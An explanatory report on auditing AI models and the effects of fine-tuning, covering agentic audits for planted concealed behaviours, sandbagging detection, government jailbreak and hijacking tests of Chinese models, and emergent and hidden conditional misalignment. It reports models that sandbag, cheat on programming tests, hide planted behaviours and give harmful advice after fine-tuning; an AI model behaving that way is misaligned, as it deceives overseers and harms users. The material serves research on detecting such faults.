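The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most configurations it also had one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the audit 16 times for each model and configuration.

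| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Control of the raw text, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| A helper model that chose the first words of the audited model's replies | 51.6% |
| A helper model that had it write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that had it continue plain text | 58.0% |
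| A white-box tool that altered its internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools that only questioned the model therefore beat the white-box tools, which read or changed its internals. The white-box tools did help on models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on demonstrations, and they lowered the success rate by about 3.5 to 4 points on models with the stronger concealment training.

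Results also varied by behaviour. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever a user discussed specific legislation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a second model that describes this activity in words. It succeeded in 15 with each of two questioning tools. None of the white-box tools helped the agent find the favouritism towards Anthropic's researchers. When a helper model had the audited model write users' messages, the audited model invented users who worked at Anthropic, and the agent followed up this clue.

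Extra evidence sometimes misled the agent. Models altered to be more honest often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. In other cases the autoencoder pointed to programming tests, but the agent failed to guess that the model was cheating on them. A human expert, or a stronger agent, might make better use of the same evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident during training.

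The success of the questioning tools is not a strong argument against open weights. These tools count as black-box because they use only a model's inputs and outputs, but they need control over the raw text. Anyone who has downloaded the weights has that control, but ordinary customers of a closed model may not. A closed developer could offer it through an API without releasing the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues also needed an open-weight model for their study, and because they published their altered models, others can repeat it.

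White-box tools did better at detecting sandbagging, where a model scores lower on a test than it could. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues, from UK AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, had one team prepare five models and another try to identify which were sandbagging. Three of the five were not sandbagging but had odd behaviors, such as overusing double negatives.

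In 160 person-hours without permission to train the models, the auditors classified one of the five correctly. They missed one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three that were not sandbagging. Reading transcripts and changing the prompts misled them. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained to recognise signs of deception in a model's internal activity, correctly flagged one sandbagging model across many tests, but the double negatives also triggered them. In 80 further hours, with fine-tuning allowed, the auditors caught the sandbagging model they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly.

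The two studies may differ because their auditors were looking for different things. A model that flatters its users does so in its answers, so an auditor can find this by asking the right questions. A sandbagging model can give the same wrong answers as a weaker model, so its answers contain little evidence of sandbagging. The second study had only one team of auditors, whose opponents were trying to fool them, as a dishonest developer might. It is too small to show how often probes would work in real audits, but it gives a good reason not to rely on answers alone when a model may be hiding dangerous abilities.

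### The American tests of DeepSeek

Government testers have had white-box access to Chinese open-weight models for some time. On 30 September 2025 CAISI published tests of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1). President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models. CAISI compared the three with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks.

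| What CAISI tested | Result | Were the weights necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Programming and hacking | The best American model solved over 20% more tasks than V3.1 | No |
| Hijacking, in which an attacker plants malicious instructions in material that an AI agent reads | R1-0528 was 12 times more likely to follow them than the leading American models | No |
| Jailbreaking, in which a user words a request so as to get past refusals | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of malicious requests, the American models 8% | No |
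| Inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many | Only to show that they came from the model itself |
| Cost | One American model did similar work for 35% less than V3.1 | No |

CAISI could have obtained all these results, except the one on political content, by sending questions to DeepSeek's API. A Chinese company might censor its own service with a filter, which would not affect people who run the model elsewhere. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the downloaded weights itself, so the bias appeared to be part of the model. V3.1 repeated the narratives in 5% of its answers in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2–3% for the American models.

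The weights still made the tests easier to carry out. CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, a later Chinese model, by downloading the weights from Hugging Face and running them on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's API (*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*, 2026), so Z.ai could not refuse permission, watch the tests or change the model halfway through. CAISI had to use cloud APIs for the American models.

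CAISI measured only how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2 through prompts, and described the results as a lower bound. It did not use the weights to study the model's internals or to remove its refusals. It tested the safeguards of the American closed models with their hosts' filters switched on, while GLM-5.2 ran without any filters that Z.ai might use. This is a fair comparison for someone choosing between a closed service and a private copy of GLM-5.2, but it does not show which model is safer on its own. CAISI also warns that Z.ai's service might give different results.

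CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which wants American companies to lead the industry. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Readers therefore have a reason to check CAISI's work, and because the weights are open, anyone can download R1-0528 and try to jailbreak it. But some of CAISI's tests are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the whole evaluation.

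### What changed after the first DeepSeek tests

In its next DeepSeek assessment, published in May 2026, CAISI committed itself in advance to a set of tests, so it could not choose them to suit a conclusion. DeepSeek's own figures suggested that its new V4 Pro was about as capable as the best American models of two months earlier. CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind and closer to GPT-5. To combine its tests, CAISI used a method from school examinations, in which the probability that model i solves task j depends on the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

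P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by fitting them to the pattern of right and wrong answers. V4 Pro scored 800 on the resulting scale and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times V4 Pro's. The method requires only the models' answers, so the most useful check on DeepSeek's claims came from testing the model on a private set of questions rather than from examining its weights.

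V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, which reversed the earlier finding on cost. The May assessment did not cover hijacking or jailbreaking, so it does not show whether DeepSeek had fixed those faults. In July CAISI found that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which seemed more resistant than other Chinese open-weight models. That is encouraging, but Z.ai is a different company from DeepSeek, and the result is not evidence that CAISI's earlier tests caused an improvement.

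CAISI also found political censorship in another company's model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. The model was about as heavily censored in Chinese as R1-0528, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An auditor who tested it only in English would have missed most of the censorship, with or without access to the weights.

People kept using Chinese models despite the criticism. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had already risen by nearly 1,000% between January 2025 and the first tests, and Chinese models took a majority of the traffic on OpenRouter in 2026. Their users may not have known about the tests, or may have cared more about price.

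### The configuration file of Rakuten AI 3.0

Users traced Rakuten AI 3.0 to DeepSeek V3 by reading the files that came with the model. Rakuten's model card on Hugging Face credited "the best from the open-source community" without naming an earlier model.

A model's configuration file specifies what kind of network software must build before loading the weights. According to the news site Coinlive, users opened this file for Rakuten's model and found the label "deepseek_v3". The model's size and the length of text it could handle also matched DeepSeek V3. Rakuten says the model has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token.

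This is strong evidence of the model's origin but not proof, because a company could use DeepSeek's design and train its own weights from scratch. Anyone can test the origin more directly by comparing Rakuten's weights with those of DeepSeek V3, because both companies have published their weights. If Rakuten had sold the model only through an API, outsiders would have had to guess its origin from its answers.

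Knowing a model's origin helps users decide what to check. A model built on V3 may have inherited political bias or weak safeguards, since CAISI found both in the later V3.1. Rakuten's additional training may have reduced these problems or added others, so users would need to test the finished model. Tse and colleagues warn that one flaw can spread to many products built on the same open model. Without V3's training data, users may learn which model a flaw came from but not what caused it.

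### White-box access for chosen auditors

A closed developer could let selected auditors examine a model's internals without publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest three ways to prevent leaks:

- **Technical:** auditors work through a special API that runs their analyses on the developer's servers. They could first develop a test on a mock version of the model and data, then submit it to run on the real ones.
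- **Physical:** auditors work in a secure room on the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites in this way.
- **Legal:** auditors sign confidentiality agreements and follow rules on conflicts of interest, as financial auditors do.

None of these is entirely secure. An API that returns enough detail about a model's internal calculations could let an auditor reconstruct some of the weights. But developers already trust their employees with this information, and Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be the greater risk because competitors regularly try to hire them.

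Chosen auditors could also see the training data and the developer's internal test results, which publishers of open weights usually withhold. If Anthropic gives its embedded evaluators the access it has promised, they could learn more about why Claude behaves as it does than anyone could learn about DeepSeek V3 from its weights.

Developers have little reason to grant such access unless a law requires it, because auditors might find faults that damage a company's reputation or expose it to lawsuits. Casper and colleagues warn that a superficial audit can be worse than none if it persuades the public or regulators to trust an unsafe model. They want every audit report to describe the auditors' access and methods, so that readers can judge what the audit might have missed. The Illinois law requires yearly audits but does not mention access to the weights.

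### Protection for researchers nobody has chosen

Researchers without an agreement with the developer can still open an account and test a closed model, but they must accept the terms of service. A test of whether the model will help with a crime can look exactly like an attempt to commit one, so the developer may close the researcher's account or threaten to sue.

A legal safe harbour would reduce this risk. The developer would promise, or be required by law, not to sue or suspend researchers who test a model in good faith, protect other people's data and report dangerous faults privately before publishing them. If the developer decided who qualifies, it could exclude its critics, so a university consortium or public body might be a better judge. A developer could reasonably object that criminals would pose as researchers, and might still want to block the most dangerous requests while it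 checked who was making them.

Such protection would let more people test closed models, but they would still have only black-box access. A researcher who downloads a model under the MIT licence has no account to lose and does not need the developer's approval to publish. Criminal law still applies to researchers testing either kind of model, for example if they break into someone else's computer during a test.

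### Who can publish and who can act

The three routes give auditors different powers:

| | Published weights | Auditor under contract | Researcher with an ordinary account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Nobody; anyone can begin | Usually the developer | Nobody, but the developer can close the account |
| What the auditor can examine | The weights, but rarely the training data | Whatever the contract allows, including data and staff | The model's answers |
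| Who decides what to publish | The auditor | The auditor, within limits set by the contract | The auditor, who may lose access afterwards |
| Who can correct a fault | Each user, in their own copy | The developer, for every user | The developer, for every user |

Better access does not guarantee that anyone will act on a finding. Amazon's researchers did not have the weights of Claude Fable 5, yet their report led to a government order and a new safeguard for every user. CAISI had the weights of R1-0528 and could publish its results without asking DeepSeek, but it could not make DeepSeek fix the model. DeepSeek could not fix the copies people had already downloaded. Those copies are as easy to jailbreak as when CAISI tested the model, unless their owners have retrained them.

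## What outsiders have learned and repaired by fine-tuning

Anyone who has a model's weights can retrain it to study how training changes its behaviour or to remove a fault the developer has left in place, and researchers have done both with open-weight models. However, one of the best-known discoveries about fine-tuning came from work on a closed model. People who retrain a model can also unintentionally weaken its safeguards.

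### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming tasks. In each example a user asked for help with Python code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. The retrained model wrote insecure code in over 80% of cases, according to laSexta's *Los humanos deberían ser esclavizados por la IA*. It also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. El País's *Una IA entrenada para el mal sugiere matar maridos y esclavizar a humanos* (2026) reports that it advised a bored user to take expired medicines and one tired of her husband to consider hiring a killer. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

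In the researchers' main test, the original GPT-4o gave no such answers, and the retrained version gave them 20% of the time. El País gives a rate of 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The 20% figure comes from eight questions the researchers selected for bringing out interesting behaviour. On 48 questions they had chosen in advance, the rate was 6%, as *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out. The 6% figure is the better guide to how often the model misbehaved in general.

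Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. Neither group showed the effect, so flawed code alone did not explain it. The effect also appeared in open-weight models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) names GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct as the most affected of the models Betley and colleagues tested.

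The researchers did not need GPT-4o's weights to discover this. OpenAI sells fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads examples, and OpenAI trains and hosts the modified model. The customer can then prompt the model but cannot examine its internals to find out why it changed.

### What researchers found inside the models

OpenAI's own staff could examine GPT-4o's internal activity. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to split this activity into 2.1 million features, or candidate concepts. They looked for features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning, and narrowed these to ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most important was active in text about toxic characters. One explanation is that a model learns about such characters from its original training data, and fine-tuning on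 bad answers makes it behave more like them.

Outsiders could not repeat this analysis on GPT-4o, but Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did similar work on four open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. The resulting models gave misaligned answers to 17% to 35% of test questions, compared with at most 0.42% for versions trained on good advice.

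To test whether a feature caused the misbehaviour, they added it to the model's internal activity while the model was running:

h′ = h + α · d

Here h is the activity at one layer of the model, d is the direction that represents the feature, and α sets the strength of the change. Increasing a single feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, without any harmful fine-tuning. Reducing a feature in a misaligned Gemma 2 9B lowered its rate of misaligned answers to about 1%. Randomly chosen features had almost no effect. But only about a fifth of the features the researchers had selected as likely causes produced misalignment, so a plausible description of a feature is weak evidence of what it does.

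Vetter and colleagues then searched a million web pages for text that activated the harmful features, and found many stories about villains and domination. They used a public collection of pages because the developers had not disclosed their training data. Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably cause misalignment, but it did when a language model first turned the material into questions and answers. The format or wording of the examples therefore seems to matter as well as their subject.

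Giordani prefers another explanation, that harmful fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training. He compared three versions of the same Qwen model: the one before safety training, the finished assistant, and the assistant after fine-tuning on insecure code. He measured the probability each assigned to a harmful answer about killing dangerous humans. The finished assistant gave it a very low probability, while the other two gave it similar, much higher ones. He could make this comparison because Alibaba had also published the version from before safety training.

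*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found only a weak correlation between the scores of the original and misaligned models across individual questions. It averaged about 0.3, which accounts for roughly 9% of the variation. If the model had simply returned to its earlier state, it should misbehave on the same questions as before. Erosion may be part of the explanation, but the new training data also matters.

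### How general the effect is

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, and confirmed the effect in GPT-4o. Of the open-weight models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which were among the largest, showed it in both training runs. This does not contradict the results from smaller models, because Vetter and colleagues used bad advice instead of insecure code. To know whether a particular dataset is dangerous, a developer has to test it on the model in question.

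Because the models were open-weight, Schreiber and Goldstein could also save copies during training and see when the misalignment appeared. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after 8 of 40 steps, before they could detect any wider misalignment. Someone fine-tuning a model for ordinary work could therefore often avoid the misalignment by stopping earlier. Schreiber and Goldstein could not get intermediate copies of GPT-4o from OpenAI's service, so they lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to 3% of its usual value. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment while keeping almost all of the coding skill.

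A single misalignment rate can also hide which behaviours have changed. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. Models with nearly the same overall rate differed greatly in which behaviours had become more common. They regard the cause of emergent misalignment as unsettled, because researchers have tested each explanation with different models, data and training methods. With open weights, researchers can test the competing explanations on the same models.

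### Perplexity's retrained DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek-R1 avoided questions that are politically sensitive in China or answered them in line with the Chinese government's position. According to eWeek, the American search company Perplexity wanted to use the model's reasoning ability in its own products but considered the censorship an obstacle. It retrained R1 to answer such questions and published the new weights as R1 1776. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* describes the retraining as specialised post-training, meaning further training after the main run.

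Perplexity could correct R1's answers without persuading DeepSeek that they were faulty, because DeepSeek had released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone change it and share the result. If a closed model avoids a subject, its customers can complain or switch to another supplier, but they cannot publish a corrected version.

Perplexity tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 examples in several languages. People and language models judged how likely it was to evade a question or give an overly sanitised answer. The company also checked that retraining had not damaged the model's mathematics and reasoning. Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes the new model as "unbiased, accurate, and factual".

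This description goes further than the test supports. A model that stops evading questions can still answer them wrongly, or replace one political bias with another. Perplexity also chose the questions and judges used to test its own model. The results are good reason to think it reduced evasion on the subjects it tested, but they do not independently confirm that the model is unbiased.

Anyone with enough hardware can check the claim by running R1 and R1 1776 and asking both the same questions. The questions should be in several languages, because censorship can vary by language, as it did in CAISI's tests of Kimi K2 Thinking. Testers could also ask about unrelated subjects to see whether retraining had weakened other refusals. To repeat Perplexity's measurement exactly, they would also need its questions and its instructions to the judges.

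### Repairs that hide a fault

In research on emergent misalignment, Wang and colleagues reported that about 200 harmless examples were enough to restore a GPT-4o model they had trained on insecure code. Later work suggests that such a model can appear repaired while still being misaligned, which is a reason to test repairs under unusual conditions.

In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembled the original coding tasks, for example by asking for the answer as a Python string. The same pattern appeared when the researchers mixed good and bad examples from the start. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 22.3%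 of its answers were misaligned when it had to fill in a coding template. They also found this effect of mixed training in the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1.

In another of their experiments, some of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients, and all the other recipes were safe. The model then gave harmful advice to users bored on a fishing trip but not to users bored on a road trip. An auditor who did not know about the fish recipes would have little reason to ask about fishing.

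An accidental difference between datasets can make a repair look stronger than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, which then resisted the second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the second round of risky training worked.

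A single set of ordinary questions cannot rule out a hidden fault in R1 1776, though these results do not show that it has one. Because the weights are published, other people can try different prompts and look for traces of the old behaviour in the model's internal activity.

Even a complete repair helps only people who install it. R1 1776 did not change the copies of R1 that people had already downloaded, and hosts could keep selling the original. Tse and colleagues point out that the makers of products built on an open-weight model may not adopt a correction. By contrast, when outside testers found in 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss, its open-weight model.

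### Safeguards lost by accident

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when no one is trying to remove them. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training examples could make a safety-trained model somewhat less safe. For example, someone who adapts a model to a company's writing style might unknowingly make it refuse fewer dangerous requests.

Newer studies support this finding but report effects of different sizes. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 experiment by Rim and colleagues in which harmless fine-tuning increased harmful responses by 6.51% in models that use all their weights for every token. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from a public website. The lowest-rated answers caused the most misalignment, but the highest-rated ones also caused some.

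Fine-tuning can also damage a skill that the new examples don't involve. In *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI programming tools, researchers fine-tuned open-weight Llama and Qwen models on text that contained no code. The models then wrote code that worked as well as before or better but had more security flaws. Hazardous text raised the number of flaws by 34%, more than twice the increase from harmless text. A software company that checked only whether the code ran correctly would miss the added flaws.

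Other experiments found that fine-tuning on good examples did little harm. The models that Vetter and colleagues trained on sound advice almost never gave misaligned answers, but the test's eight open-ended questions could not show whether a model had become more willing to help with dangerous requests. Domingues and colleagues did include dangerous requests, and still found almost no effect overall in their comparison models trained on harmless examples. Since the studies disagree, anyone who fine-tunes a model needs to retest its refusals, as well as its general behaviour and the skill they wanted to improve.

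Fine-tuning an open-weight model puts a burden on small users. A hospital that fine-tunes one on its own records becomes responsible for checks it might not know how to carry out. It could ask an outside laboratory to test the modified model, but if the hospital published nothing, other people would not know that the model had changed.

### Fine-tuning through the developer

A closed developer that offers fine-tuning as a service could take over some of these checks. It can inspect a customer's examples before training, test the modified model afterwards, monitor how people use it, or refuse the job. The customer does not need to buy hardware but must send its examples to the developer, which may be unacceptable if they contain medical records or trade secrets.

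Harmful training data is difficult to screen out because it does not always look harmful. The bad advice that Vetter and colleagues used had been through safety classifiers and a filter for obvious harm, but it still caused misalignment. Wang and colleagues found that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Tests after training can also miss problems. In Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, models with hidden faults behaved well on the usual questions.

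Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and poisonous recipes through OpenAI's service. Whatever screening OpenAI used did not prevent this, though OpenAI may treat researchers differently from other customers. Casper and colleagues also cite several studies that weakened closed models' safeguards through fine-tuning services. Keeping the weights private therefore does not by itself protect a model from harmful fine-tuning, but it lets the developer switch off a bad version.

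This control can hinder research. If the developer retires a model or stops offering fine-tuning for it, the modified versions would become unavailable too. Other researchers could then no longer repeat an experiment like the one on GPT-4o, whereas they can repeat one on Qwen2.5-Coder for as long as someone keeps a copy of the weights.

A fine-tuning service also determines which models outsiders can study this way. The experiments published in April and May 2026 used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although OpenAI already had stronger models. Their results cannot show how GPT-6 Astra would respond to the same training. But anyone with the hardware has been able to fine-tune Moonshot's strongest models since the company published their weights.

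A hosted service that fine-tunes open-weight models is an option between these two. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers used one such service, Tinker, to fine-tune two open-weight Qwen models, the larger with 397 billion weights, and used OpenAI's service to fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI's service changed all the weights of the GPT models, while the researchers used a cheaper method on the Qwen models that trains only a small set of added weights. A researcher without their own hardware can therefore sometimes change a closed model more extensively than an open one. But if Tinker closed, the original Qwen weights would still be available, and another service could continue the work.

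### What it takes to fine-tune Kimi K3

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. To change all of them with a common training method, a computer has to keep about 16 bytes in memory for each weight:

| Item | Bytes per weight |
|---|---|
| The weight in the form used for calculation | 2 |
| The gradient, which shows how to change it | 2 |
| A more precise copy of the weight | 4 |
| Two running averages of past gradients | 8 |
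| Total | 16 |

The memory required is therefore:

2.8 trillion × 16 bytes = 44.8 trillion bytes, or about 45 terabytes

Full fine-tuning would take at least 560 high-end graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each to hold all of this, and more in practice because the computer also has to store intermediate results for each example. Kimi K3 uses only some of its weights for each token, but different tokens use different ones, so all of them have to be available.

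Running the model takes much less memory. The published files are compressed to 1.56 terabytes, as Willison reports, which is a little over half a byte per weight. About 20 of the same processors could hold them.

Lighter methods of fine-tuning start from these compressed weights and leave them unchanged. The most common is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A model stores its weights in large tables, or matrices. Instead of changing a matrix W, LoRA trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, and adds their product:

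W′ = W + s · B · A

The number s controls the strength of the addition. If W has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it contains 100 million weights. At rank 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they contain only 640,000 numbers, 0.64% as many. Training requires gradients and running averages only for these. Training so few numbers is often enough to change behaviour substantially. Rao and colleagues produced emergent misalignment with LoRA at rank 1, the smallest possible.

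If the weights added to Kimi K3 equaled 1% of its own, they would need about 0.45 terabytes at 16 bytes each. The compressed model and the added weights would together take up about 2 terabytes, which 26 processors could hold. The training software would also have to work with K3's compressed format. The table below compares this approach with full fine-tuning and with a much smaller model. The rental costs assume an illustrative price of $3 per processor per hour.

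| Task | Minimum memory | 80-gigabyte processors | Rental cost per day | Who could afford it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning of Kimi K3 | 45 TB | 560 | About $40,000 | Large companies, governments and a few well-funded laboratories |
| LoRA on compressed Kimi K3 | 2 TB | 26 | About $1,900 | Start-ups, universities and government testers |
| Holding Kimi K3 without training it | 1.56 TB | 20 | About $1,400 | The same groups |
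| LoRA on a model with 27 billion weights, compressed to half a byte each | 18 GB | 1 | About $70 | Most researchers and many individuals |

Vetter and colleagues used the method in the last row for Gemma 3 27B. The figures exclude the cost of preparing data, failed attempts and people able to run such a large system. Tse and colleagues make the same point about attackers, and expect misuse of the largest open-weight models through fine-tuning to come mainly from those with substantial resources.

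A hosted service could spread the cost of the hardware over many customers. But most hosts would first need an agreement with Moonshot to offer fine-tuning of Kimi K3, because the model's licence treats selling fine-tuning like selling access. Researchers who used such a host would depend indirectly on Moonshot's permission.

Most independent experiments therefore use smaller models, and their results may not apply to the largest ones. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, has 671 billion weights, less than a quarter as many as Kimi K3. In their insecure-code experiment, the effect appeared consistently only in open-weight models with more than 200 billion weights, so a researcher who could afford only smaller ones might have concluded that the effect did not exist.
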